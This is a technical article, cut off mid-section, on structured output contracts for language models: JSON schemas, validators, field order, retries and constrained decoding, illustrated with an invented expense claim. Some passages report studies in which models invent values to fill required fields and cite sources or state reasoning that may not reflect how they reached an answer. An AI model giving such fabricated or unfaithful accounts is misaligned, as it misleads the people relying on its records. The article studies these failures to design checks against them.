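# Structured output contracts for language-model reasoning: design, checking and effect on reliability

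## What a structured output contract is

A structured output contract is a set of rules that requires a language model to give its answer, and usually the reasoning behind it, in fixed fields that a program can read and check. The rules also specify what the program checks and what happens when a check fails. Developers write such contracts when software, rather than a person, reads the model's output first. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives web navigation, data extraction and tool use as examples.

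*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of six ways to build business applications on language models, points out that a fluent reply with a missing field can break a pipeline, while a well-formed one can still contain the wrong amount. A missing field is fairly easy to deal with, but a wrong amount is much harder.

In an invented example, an employee submits an expense claim with receipts for dinner (48.00 euros), lunch (31.50) and wine (22.00). The company's policy excludes alcohol and caps the payment on a claim at 75.00 euros. A language model gets the receipts and the policy and has to work out the payment. The right answer is 75.00, because the two meals come to 79.50, which is over the cap.

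### How a language model writes its answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be a single token, while a number such as 79.50 may take several. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it, and the loop starts again until a token that marks the end comes up. (Constrained decoding, the strictest way to impose a format, adds one operation to this loop: it rules out every token that would break the format.)

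Because the loop only runs forwards, a payment written before the sum cannot draw on the written sum, and it is not amended afterwards. This is one reason developers ask for a chain of thought, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* as a sequence of intermediate steps that lead to the response. For the expense claim, it might read: "Dinner and lunch make 79.50. Wine does not count. The cap is 75.00, so pay 75.00." When the model writes the payment, the sum is already part of the text it is continuing.

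Some models do much of their reasoning out of sight. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes "reasoning tokens" that the model generates in addition to its visible output. Developers cannot see these tokens through the programming interface, but they pay for them, and the tokens take up room in the model's context. Users get a summary of the reasoning instead, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. A contract's required format applies only to the visible answer, so even a record with a field for reasoning may leave out a longer stretch of hidden reasoning.

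### JSON and JSON Schema

Most contracts use JSON, a plain text format for data. A JSON object is a set of named fields in braces, and a field can hold a string, a number, true or false, null, a list or another object. The right answer to the expense claim could look like this:

```json
{
  "counted": ["dinner", "lunch"],
  "eligible_total": 79.50,
  "payment": 75.00
}
```

One such output, produced under a contract, is a record. A schema lays down which fields a record may have and what may stand in them. The usual language for writing one is JSON Schema, and a schema is itself a JSON document:

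```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "counted": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"enum": ["dinner", "lunch", "wine"]}
    },
    "eligible_total": {"type": "number"},
    "payment": {"type": "number", "maximum": 75}
  },
  "required": ["counted", "eligible_total", "payment"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

In JSON Schema (2020), the keyword `type` restricts a value to a kind such as number or string, and `enum` restricts it to a fixed list. The last two lines of the schema require all three fields and forbid any others.

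A validator is a program that tests a record against a schema and accepts or rejects it. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for a future internet standard, specifies that the result may depend only on the schema and the input, and notes that most keywords work without looking up data elsewhere in the same record. So the schema above can require `eligible_total` to be a number, but not to equal the sum of the receipts.

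The order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning, but a model has to write them in some order. The service described in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* follows the order in the schema.

### Three records for the same claim

The invented claim comes with three possible records. All of them satisfy the schema.

| Record | `counted` | `eligible_total` | `payment` | Right payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
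| Sound record | dinner, lunch | 79.50 | 75.00 | yes |
| Wine record | dinner, lunch, wine | 101.50 | 75.00 | yes |
| Mis-added record | dinner, lunch | 69.50 | 69.50 | no |

In the wine record, the model ignored the rule on alcohol, but the cap happens to hide the mistake. If the cap were 110.00 euros, the same reasoning would pay out 101.50, which is 22.00 too much. In the mis-added record, the model picked the right receipts but added them wrongly. The wrong total falls below the cap, so the employee loses 5.50 euros.

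### The five parts of a contract

Papers use the word "contract" for different sets of rules. The "output schema contract" in *STaR-DRO* (2026), a paper on labelling messages, has three constraints: each entry has exactly three fields, the output is a list, and every quoted span is copied verbatim from the source message. An ordinary schema can express the first two but not the third, because a validator checks the output without access to the source message. *TAB-PO* (2026) uses nearly the same name for a set of rules that also covers which labels and links are allowed and how much of the input the output must cover. To distinguish these kinds of rules, it helps to divide a contract into five parts: the schema, the meaning of its fields, the enforcement, the checks and the response to failure.

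A contract needs to explain in words what its fields mean, because a schema alone leaves this open. For example, `eligible_total` could be the sum before the cap or after it. A record with 75.00 in that field is valid on either reading, but useful to an auditor on only one. The "output contract" in *The Price of Thought* (2026), a study of language models that trade financial assets, includes such an explanation. Its schema requires a score between -1 and 1, and its instructions define the score as an estimate of relative return over the next five trading sessions, with the strongest candidate near the top of the range.

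Enforcement is whatever makes the model follow the schema, from an instruction in the prompt to constrained decoding. It does not always cover the whole schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that most of the company's helper libraries remove limits its service does not support, such as `minimum` and `maximum`, before sending the schema. In the recommended method, the library then validates the response. Under this arrangement, the 75.00 limit on `payment` would not constrain the model while it writes, so a program would have to catch any violation afterwards.

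Such a test is one of the checks, which run once the record exists. Many of them test for things the schema doesn't cover. *Prober.ai* (2026), a tool that questions students about their essays, lets the model attach an excerpt from the essay to each question. Decoding constraints guarantee that the excerpt field holds text or null, but not that the student wrote the text, so the server searches the essay for the exact string. For the expense claim, the obvious checks are to add up the counted receipts and confirm that they include no alcohol.

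The response to failure is the part developers most easily leave out. Prober.ai's server silently drops an excerpt that it cannot find, which is reasonable when the only loss is a highlighted passage. Doing the same with an expense claim would leave an employee unpaid, so it would be better to ask the model once more and, if that fails, pass the claim to a person. The trading study fixes its rules for retries and repairs without looking at later returns, because researchers who chose repairs after seeing the returns could unintentionally bias the result. When a task stays invalid, all 25 assets in it get a neutral score of zero. This made very little difference with DeepSeek's model, where the neutral score replaced 15 of 404,400 rows.

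### Why a request for JSON falls short

The simplest way to get JSON from a model is to ask for it. A model asked for "the answer in JSON" might return `{"answer": "75 euros"}` one time and `{"total": 79.5, "pay": 75}` the next. Both are valid JSON, but a program that expects a number in a field called `payment` can't use either.

Providers have closed part of this gap. Willison recalls in *OpenAI*, a weblog post on the company's August 2024 release, that developers could already request JSON or a function call from OpenAI's models before then. They usually got what they wanted, but had no guarantee that the output would match a schema or even parse. OpenAI's documentation now distinguishes "JSON mode", which aims only for output that parses, from Structured Outputs, which also makes the output match a schema. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the output matches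 the schema unless the model refuses the request or the response is cut short. A refusal arrives in a separate field outside the schema, and the developer's program has to handle it.

At best, such a service enforces a schema. The developer still has to write the schema, say what the fields mean, decide what to check and plan for failures. OpenAI warns that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes" in the field values.

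### Four properties of a record

A record is valid if it parses and satisfies the schema, and correct if its answer is right. Shapiro and colleagues score every output separately for structure and for agreement with the facts of the task. The mis-added record, for example, is valid but pays the wrong sum. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a real case from tests on a small model. Asked for a 30-minute meeting, the model produced a calendar record with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would have booked it. A valid but wrong record like this is harder to catch than broken JSON because its form shows no sign of the error.

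A record is grounded if each claim in it is supported by the input or source the claim points to. The wine record is correct but not grounded, because it treats the wine as eligible when the policy excludes alcohol. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes grounding, which ties claims to documents that the user has chosen, from factuality, which ties them to common knowledge of the world. If the company's system supplies last year's policy, with a cap of 60.00, a record that pays 60.00 is fully grounded in what the model received, but it is wrong. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) likewise counts grounded sentences as failures if they are off-topic or incorrect.

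The meaning of "grounded" varies, which can mislead readers. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of legal research tools, counts an answer as grounded only if it rests on the law that governs the case. Computer scientists would often call an answer grounded if it rests on any document the system supplied.

A record is faithful if the reasoning it states is the reasoning that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Wallat and colleagues complain that some work on citations uses "faithfulness" for what is here called groundedness. They give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have known the answer from its training and then attached a document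 that agreed. The sound record could arise in the same way, if the model had settled on 75.00 because big claims usually hit the cap and then filled in a sum that led there. Every field would be correct and well supported, but the record would give a false account of how the model reached its answer.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of that answer into a summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. This one case doesn't reveal how the model found the answer, but it shows that the citation could depend on a few matching words, so a well-formed citation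 is poor evidence that the model used the source.

When two routes lead to the same value, checking the answer cannot show which one the model took. A payment of 75.00, for example, fits the sound record and the wine record equally well. *GT-FENG* (2026), a paper on tracing wrong answers to documented rules, argues that in such cases no procedure with access only to the question, the answer and the rules can identify the process inside the model. Stated reasoning gives a checker more to work with, but it is still the model's own output. Researchers cannot observe the underlying process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so they rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can differ between tasks and models.

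The four properties also do not build on one another. "Pay 75.00 euros", written as a sentence, is correct but not valid. The record with the addition error is incorrect, but it may be an entirely faithful report of the faulty arithmetic behind it.

### The case for contracts

The argument for contracts is that a program can check fields more directly than prose. It can find `eligible_total` by name, compare it with the receipts or with the same field in other claims, and recompute it. One line of code can reject the mis-added record, because 48.00 plus 31.50 is 79.50, not 69.50. A paragraph of prose may contain the same figures, but a person or another model must first work out which number is the total, and may get that wrong.

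In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from figures to steps of reasoning. They trained a model to write its reasoning as named steps, each with marked inputs and outputs, in a notation similar to Python code. On some medical questions, the model first lists the rules that apply and then evaluates them one by one. A program can count both, and if there are fewer evaluations than rules, the model has skipped at least one. They give an example of reasoning with three flaws and a correct final answer, much like the wine record. Training that rewarded only final answers would reinforce this flawed reasoning.

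All of this depends on three assumptions that need testing. The first is that a model answers about as well when filling in fields as when writing free prose, which researchers dispute. The second is that programs can catch the errors that matter. Ray observes that retries help with malformed JSON but not with wrong answers in valid form. The third is that the model actually took the steps it stated; otherwise, auditing those steps doesn't reveal how it reached its answer.

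## Designing the record so that it can be checked

A program can only check what a record contains. In the simple schema for the expense claim, the `counted` field lists receipts by name, so a program can detect that the wine is among them. It can't determine whether the model misread the receipt, overlooked the rule on alcohol or assumed that the rule didn't apply. A developer who wants to know this has to include fields for it in the schema, so it makes sense to choose the checks before the fields.

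### From checks to fields

Suppose the company numbers the receipts R1 (dinner), R2 (lunch) and R3 (wine). In its policy, rule P1 allows meals, P2 excludes alcohol and P3 sets the cap. The finance department wants six checks, and each needs certain fields.

| Check | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| Every receipt appears exactly once | `receipt` |
| The amount matches the receipt | `quote`, `amount` |
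| The policy rule supports the decision | `rule`, `decision` |
| The decision rests only on what the receipt states | `assumption` |
| The counted amounts add up to the total | `amount`, `decision`, `eligible_total` |
| The payment is the smaller of the total and the cap | `eligible_total`, `cap`, `payment` |

The developer can leave out any field that no check and no reader uses.

Each claim in the record then needs a pointer to its evidence. An identifier such as R3 lets a program look up the receipt, and an exact quotation lets it search for the words, as Prober.ai's server does with student essays. It helps to keep the pointer next to the claim. In *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), a study of how models break reasoning into steps, every step is an object with a statement, its evidence and a true-or-false verification, so a program can tell which evidence belongs to which statement. *Measuring the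 sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) describes a looser design for hospital discharge summaries, in which the model fills dozens of fields and puts its evidence, quoted or paraphrased, in a free-text field. This may help a doctor reviewing the record, but a program can't search the summary for a paraphrase.

Assumptions should have a separate field. If the dinner receipt said only "Set menu 48.00", the model might count it on the assumption that the menu included no wine. The receipt supports the amount but not the assumption. If both appear in one sentence of explanation, a reader can mistake the assumption for something written on the receipt. An assumption in a separate field can trigger human review.

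A step is a good size if a single check can settle it. "R1 and R2 are eligible and come to 79.50" combines two decisions and a sum, so if a check rejects it, the reviewer has to find out which part failed. Using one step per receipt avoids this. Leng and colleagues rely on the same principle when they count medical rules and evaluations.

Recording reasoning in small steps is riskier when the output is deeply nested. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) tested models with complete data and explicit rules for grouping it. The models often kept the values intact but put whole entries in the wrong place in the JSON. Sorting the input sharply reduced one kind of error, and including each entry's path in the output sharply reduced another. With both changes, every instance in the main synthetic test was correct. Adding the paths also changed the output's length and bracket structure, so it is unclear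 which of these helped. Still, a flat list in which each entry is labelled with its receipt is an easy precaution.

A closed list of values is useful when the developer knows the whole set. For example, a program can write the receipt numbers from each claim into the schema for that claim, which stops the model from citing a receipt that doesn't exist. The policy's rules are also known, but a receipt for printer paper fits none of them, so the list of rules needs a value for "no rule applies".

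The record also needs an explicit way to show that the source doesn't state a fact. The hospital schema has 17 flags for whether the summary documents certain events, and each flag has three possible values. With only yes and no, a summary that never mentions a fall would look the same as one that rules it out. Leaving the field out is ambiguous too. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on a metal-coating process, notes that a missing field can mean either that the article didn't report the value or that the model failed to find it. An explicit null is at least a claim that the value isn't in the article.

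Two benchmarks named *ExtractBench* differ on whether to treat a null and a missing field as the same thing. *ExtractBench* (February 2026) separates them and counts omission and invention as different errors. *ExtractBench* (July 2026) scores a missing field as a null. It still credits a correct null, and an invented value lowers both precision (the share of extracted values that are right) and recall (the share of expected values that the model found). A developer who wants to know why a field is empty needs to distinguish nulls from missing fields, as the February benchmark does.

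The last step is to put a version number in every record. If the finance department later redefines `eligible_total` as the sum after the cap, old records will still parse, but a program that reads them under the new definition will get the wrong figure.

### The schema for the expense claim

These steps lead to the following schema.

```json
{
  "title": "Expense claim",
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
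    "schema_version": {"const": "2.0"},
    "items": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "receipt": {"enum": ["R1", "R2", "R3"]},
          "quote": {
            "type": ["string", "null"],
            "description": "Exact line from the receipt; null if unreadable"
          },
          "amount": {
            "type": ["number", "null"],
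            "description": "Euros, as printed; null if not stated"
          },
          "assumption": {
            "type": ["string", "null"],
            "description": "Anything the decision needs that the receipt does not state"
          },
          "rule": {"enum": ["P1", "P2", "no_rule_fits"]},
          "decision": {"enum": ["count", "exclude", "cannot_decide"]}
        },
        "required": ["receipt", "quote", "amount",
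                     "assumption", "rule", "decision"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "eligible_total": {
      "type": ["number", "null"],
      "description": "Sum of the counted amounts, before the cap"
    },
    "cap": {
      "type": ["number", "null"],
      "description": "Limit in rule P3; null if not stated"
    },
    "outcome": {"enum": ["decided", "cannot_decide"]},
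    "payment": {
      "type": ["number", "null"],
      "description": "Euros to pay; null if the outcome is cannot_decide"
    }
  },
  "required": ["schema_version", "items", "eligible_total",
               "cap", "outcome", "payment"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The right answer to the claim now looks like this:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "2.0",
  "items": [
    {"receipt": "R1", "quote": "Dinner 48.00", "amount": 48.00,
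     "assumption": null, "rule": "P1", "decision": "count"},
    {"receipt": "R2", "quote": "Lunch 31.50", "amount": 31.50,
     "assumption": null, "rule": "P1", "decision": "count"},
    {"receipt": "R3", "quote": "Wine 22.00", "amount": 22.00,
     "assumption": null, "rule": "P2", "decision": "exclude"}
  ],
  "eligible_total": 79.50,
  "cap": 75.00,
  "outcome": "decided",
  "payment": 75.00
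}
```

To repeat the mistake in the wine record, the model would have to count R3 and cite a rule for it. If it cites P2, the rule and the decision contradict each other, and a program can reject the record. If it cites P1, treating wine as a meal, the program also needs a way to recognise alcohol, such as a word list. The schema makes the mistake easier to locate but doesn't prevent it.

The schema no longer limits `payment` to 75.00, because the cap is part of the policy and may change. A program now compares `cap` with the policy.

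### Order and names of the fields

In the schema above, the model copies the line from the receipt before it gives the amount, and cites the rule before it decides. Since most language models write from left to right, the order decides what each value can draw on. For a question *q*, reasons *r* and an answer *a*, the two possible orders correspond to two products:

- reasons first: P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*)
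- answer first: P(*a* | *q*) × P(*r* | *q*, *a*)

For a perfectly consistent model, both products would be equal, so the order would make no difference. Real models only approximate these probabilities, and some are much harder to approximate than others. For example, producing 75.00 directly from the receipts is harder than comparing a written 79.50 with a written cap.

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared writing the reasoning first with writing the answer first on 1,000 arithmetic problems. Each problem required finding a few numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and using them in a formula. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, got 91.8% right when it wrote the reasoning first and 29.4% when it wrote the answer first. The prompts used labelled sections rather than JSON, but a JSON schema that puts the answer first creates the same problem.

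Yu and colleagues also tested diffusion models, including LLaDA, which start from a fully masked text and can fill in its positions in almost any order. LLaDA's score fell only from 69.0% to 57.3%, because it tended to fill in easy tokens first and hard answers later. When they made LLaDA write from left to right, the loss grew, from 64.0% to 47.2%. This was still far smaller than Qwen's loss, so writing order can't explain the whole gap between the two models.

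Two later papers on diffusion models support the idea that it matters when a model commits to an answer. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) used a multiple-choice task with a one-token answer, and found that delaying this token raised accuracy more than delaying a reasoning token by the same amount. *DConstrain* (2026) tested function calls with the format enforced. When the models could fill in the fields in any order instead of the schema's, accuracy rose from 72.71% to 81.60% for one model and from 37.27% to 81.56% for another. All outputs satisfied the schema either way. Left-to-right models can't choose the order of the fields, so the developer has to pick a good one.

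The car-wash study is a more vivid example but weaker evidence. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt instructing it to work through the situation, task, action and result, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat run. Jo then tried the production prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching tool, which contains the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. Some of these, such as "Lead with specifics", push the model towards giving its conclusion first. With the production prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

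In a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. A program that read only the first line would have taken the wrong answer. But Jo tested one question on one family of models, and the two prompts differ in much more than order. The long one also asks for short answers and casts the model as a job candidate. The gap between the two profiles, which came with the same basic instructions, suggests that order wasn't the only cause.

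Some evidence, though, supports putting the verdict before the critique. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judge models decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a given criterion. The judges returned a JSON object with a critique and a true-or-false verdict. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, and better agreement between critique and verdict than the reverse order in seven. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that writes the critique first may get it wrong and then base its verdict on it.

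This advantage may be smaller than it seems. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people, and judges that gave the verdict first answered yes more often overall. A critique written after the verdict can also be tailored to it, so better agreement with the labels doesn't mean better reasons. But the result is plausible for tasks that need little reasoning. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that the effect of order also varies between models that answer questions about images.

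Putting the reasons before the answer is the better default for tasks that involve calculation or several conditions. For simple yes-or-no judgements, both orders are worth testing. The order of the visible fields may matter less with a reasoning model, because its hidden reasoning comes before all of them. Jo's trials ran with reasoning mode switched off.

Field names matter too, because the model writes each name just before its value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) compared a reasoning field called `steps` with one whose name was a full instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all intermediate steps. Everything else about the output stayed the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the longer name raised accuracy for five of seven models, by up to 7.8 percentage points, and lowered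 it for two, by up to 12.1. On a harder set, most differences were too small to be conclusive, though one model lost 17.8 points.

Llama-3.2-3B, the model that lost 12.1 points, did better than the baseline when the prompt contained the same instruction as the field name. No wording is best for every model, so a developer who renames a field should treat the schema as a new version and retest it.

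### Fields that force a wrong value

Some schemas give a model no way to indicate that the input lacks the information they require. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often this leads to invented values. Usman gave 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. The models answered in free text, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, or in JSON that required a sentiment from a fixed list, some themes and a typical quotation. Any specific reaction in an answer was invented, because the input contained none.

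| Model | Invented, free text | Invented, JSON with a way out | Invented, JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost always wrote in free text that it had no information, but always invented a reaction when the schema required one. Usman concludes that "the form itself causes hallucination", but this is too broad for most of the other models. Of the ten models that always invented a reaction under the schema, eight already did so in at least 82% of their free-text answers, so the schema could raise their rates only a little.

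Haiku and Opus mostly avoided inventing data by breaking the schema. Haiku refused in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53, usually with a written explanation that a program expecting JSON would treat as a crash. In a second test, on untranscribed support calls, Opus instead returned a small JSON object of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. A contract can provide for this kind of refusal in advance, as `outcome` does in the expense schema.

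An option to abstain is necessary but often not enough. All nine open-weight models mostly ignored it. Usman then ran five of them with constrained decoding that always permitted "insufficient evidence" as the sentiment value. In 40 trials per model, none abstained on the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. They abstained 12 times on a fourth field, for how controversial the post was, but still invented values for the other three.

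An instruction not to infer sentiment didn't reliably help either. It cut inventions in free text from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task, but made no difference to four of six models once the fields were required. These tests had only ten trials per model.

Closed lists are especially prone to invented values. For the untranscribed calls, GPT-5.5 invented a value for the required sentiment field in 20 of 20 trials. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field was free text and it could write "no quote available". When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't simply being cautious. The inputs were artificial and covered only two situations, and the rates could be quite different for another task. Usman's method of deleting a fact from the input and checking whether the record still contains it is easy to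 apply to other tasks.

*SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells models to write a hash sign in a text field, or choose the first value in a closed list, when a required field has no value and the schema gives no default. A later check can easily spot the hash sign, but it can't distinguish a first value chosen by this rule from a real answer. If `decision` in the expense schema offered only `count` and `exclude`, in that order, the rule would mark every unreadable receipt as `count`.

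A field type that is too narrow loses information in a similar way. Suppose the claim included half a bottle of wine and the schema had a `quantity` field of type `integer`. Under constrained decoding, the decoder would block the decimal point, so the model would have to record 0.5 as 0 or 1. Lijin's *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* gives the example of 51.7: once the model has written 51, it can't add the decimals, so the record contains 51 even though 52 would be closer. The fault shows up as a column of suspiciously whole numbers, or as quantities and prices that don't multiply to the printed total. Declaring the field as a `number` fixes it.

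Lijin's post appeared on the blog of a company that develops an alternative to constrained decoding. It reports one overall comparison, in which GPT-4o scored 93.63% on a function-calling benchmark with the company's method and 91.37% with constrained decoding. For lost or invented values, it gives single examples and no rates. In the first example, a receipt showed 0.46 units of bananas at 0.69 each. With OpenAI's structured outputs, GPT-5.2 returned one unit at 0.32, while its free-text answer had the right figures. The field accepted decimals, so its type didn't cause the error. Only the free-text prompt included an instruction to explain the reasoning first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The wrong record would also pass a check on the multiplication, because one times 0.32 is the right total. A field for the exact line on the receipt would let a program check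 the quantity and price against that line.

### A contract for housing reports

Kim (2026), in *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports*, tested having a program determine the evidence before the language model writes anything. The setting is South Korea's *jeonse* system, in which tenants pay a large deposit and a public institution guarantees its return. A separate forecasting model predicts the share of guarantees that will fail in the next month for each region and type of housing. The language model only turns this forecast into a report for analysts.

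Kim's "evidence contract" has eight typed fields: the forecast, a recent baseline, a direction label, the main drivers, the important periods, similar past cases, high-risk reference cases and caveats. A program fills in all of them. The direction label, for example, is "Up" or "Down" if the forecast differs from the baseline by at least three percentage points, and "Flat" otherwise. Unlike the expense schema, this contract applies to the model's input, and the output is ordinary prose. But it follows the same principle, because a program checks the report against the same fields that supply its facts.

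Five of the eight checks compare the report's direction, figures, units, drivers and dates with the contract. Another checks that the report doesn't present a high-risk case as a similar one, since a bad outcome elsewhere doesn't make that case comparable. The other two detect missing warnings about small samples and claims about causes or policy that the contract doesn't support. An appendix lists six checks instead, adding one for leftover drafting terms and omitting separate entries for dates, similar cases and sample warnings. The appendix also makes clear that a judge model helps find unsupported claims, so the audit isn't purely mechanical.

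Kim compared three ways of presenting the evidence. "Raw Data" gave the language model the time series and past cases with little organisation, "Evidence Card" added the contract, and "Structured Draft" also prescribed the order of the report without adding facts. Eight language models answered four kinds of question about 24 synthetic cases, producing 1,728 answers. Across all four questions, the card raised the average quality score from 5.82 to 6.71 out of 10. Every model improved, but GPT-4o gained only 0.21 points. The much weaker EXAONE rose from 2.15 to 4.09.

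Only the full report, one of the four questions, used all three versions. These are the shares of reports that passed each test:

| Test | Raw Data | Evidence Card | Structured Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main driver | 90.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Mentions the important period | 21.9% | 62.0% | 90.6% |
| Keeps the direction figures exact | 70.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Handles the high-risk case correctly | 77.1% | 86.5% | 91.7% |

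The biggest gain is in mentioning the important period, which the card states but the model had to find for itself in the raw version. Much of the improvement therefore comes from giving the model less to decide. It doesn't show that the models reasoned better, and Kim describes the comparisons as descriptive rather than causal. Developers can still use this result by having a program supply whatever it can already work out. For example, if the company's receipts arrive as structured data, the model doesn't need to read the amounts.

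Kim also showed a sample report to 51 analysts and other practitioners, who rated its overall helpfulness at 4.25 out of 5. About 90% agreed that the report was easy to check, but only 63% agreed that it helped them detect errors or overstatements in the explanation, the lowest rating of any item. The study had no comparison group, and nobody used the report for a live decision.

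## Making the model keep to the format

A developer can enforce a schema by describing the format in the prompt, validating each output and retrying when it fails, blocking invalid tokens while the model writes, or training the model to follow schemas. Many applications combine these methods.

| Means | When it acts | Can an output still break the schema? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | Before the model writes | Yes | A longer prompt |
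| Validating and retrying | After the model has written | Yes, if every attempt fails | Extra calls |
| Constrained decoding | At every token | Only in special cases, such as a refusal | Software that can handle the schema |
| Training | Before anyone uses the model | Yes, but less often | A training run |

### Asking in the prompt

In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how often models follow a schema when simply asked to. They collected 40,706 schemas from GitHub and a public schema store, and kept 3,746 for testing. For each test schema, they asked a model for any JSON that satisfied it and checked the output with a validator. GPT-4o succeeded on 84.47% of the basic tasks. Its success rate fell to 61.56% when a field's description added a written rule, such as a special text encoding, and to 37.14% when the model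 had to copy a string of special characters into a field.

Special characters are difficult because some of them are part of JSON's syntax. A quotation mark ends a string, so a quotation mark inside the string needs a backslash in front of it. If a receipt comes from a restaurant called The "Old" Mill and the model omits the backslashes, the string ends early and the whole record fails to parse.

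The schemas in this test averaged about 35,000 characters, so a model would probably do much better on the expense schema. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, covered a wider range of formats, with 2,035 examples in 18 formats from JSON to web pages and diagrams. For text formats such as JSON, the score is

0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keywords

where syntax is 1 if the output parses and 0 if it doesn't, and keywords is the share of expected fields and values that appear in the right place. An expense record that parses but has only half of the expected fields would get 0.6. For visual formats, 70% of the score depends on a judge model's view of the rendered image.

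The best result that Jiang and colleagues highlight is o1-mini's average of 75.58 out of 100. This score combines syntax, content and appearance, so it isn't a validity rate. Difficulty varied a lot between formats. All the models scored above 0.95 when turning text into Markdown, a simple markup language, and below 0.5 when turning it into Mermaid, a language for diagrams.

Both studies used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now several generations old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. Failures are probably still more common with long schemas and awkward strings.

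### Validating and retrying

Suppose 92% of a model's outputs are valid. If attempts were independent, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.05%. The program would average only 1.09 calls per claim, so retries seem to solve the problem with few extra calls.

But the input often causes the failure, and it stays the same on every retry. Suppose the model always fails on the 5% of claims with quotation marks in a restaurant's name, and fails on about 3% of the others at random. The overall validity rate is still 92%, but now three attempts all fail on 5% of claims, almost a hundred times the first estimate. Repeating the call is especially pointless if the program always picks the most likely token, since the same prompt should produce the same output. Adding the validator's error message to the next prompt makes more sense, because it at least changes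 the model's input.

Retries also select for validity, not correctness. Suppose 90% of valid records are right. With a single attempt, 82.8% of claims get a right record, 9.2% get a wrong-valid record (one that satisfies the schema but has a wrong answer) and 8% get none. With three independent attempts, nearly every claim gets a record, but 10% get a wrong one. Most of the records gained by retrying are right, but a few contain errors that no validator will detect.

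Retrying until the output is valid does more harm if the invalid output was the honest one. In Usman's test with the social media post, Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused to fill in a schema that gave it no way to abstain, but it invented a reaction in 13% of trials. A program that allowed up to three attempts would discard the refusals and keep the first invented reaction. If the attempts were independent and nothing else passed the validator, the program would end up with an invented reaction about a third of the time.

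### Constrained decoding, step by step

The software behind constrained decoding, often called a grammar engine, works in five steps:

1. **Compile the schema.** The engine turns the schema into an automaton or a grammar. An automaton is a set of states, each with a list of the characters that may come next and the state that each one leads to. A grammar is a set of rules for building text out of symbols such as strings, numbers and commas. It can handle nesting of any depth, because its parser keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open.
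2. **Find the allowed tokens.** The engine works out which tokens could come next without making a valid record impossible.
3. **Mask the rest.** It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. **Renormalise.** It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. **Sample.** The sampling rule picks a token, the engine updates its state, and the process returns to the second step.

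If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, given the prompt and the text so far, and *m*(*t*) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) × *m*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*v*) × *m*(*v*)

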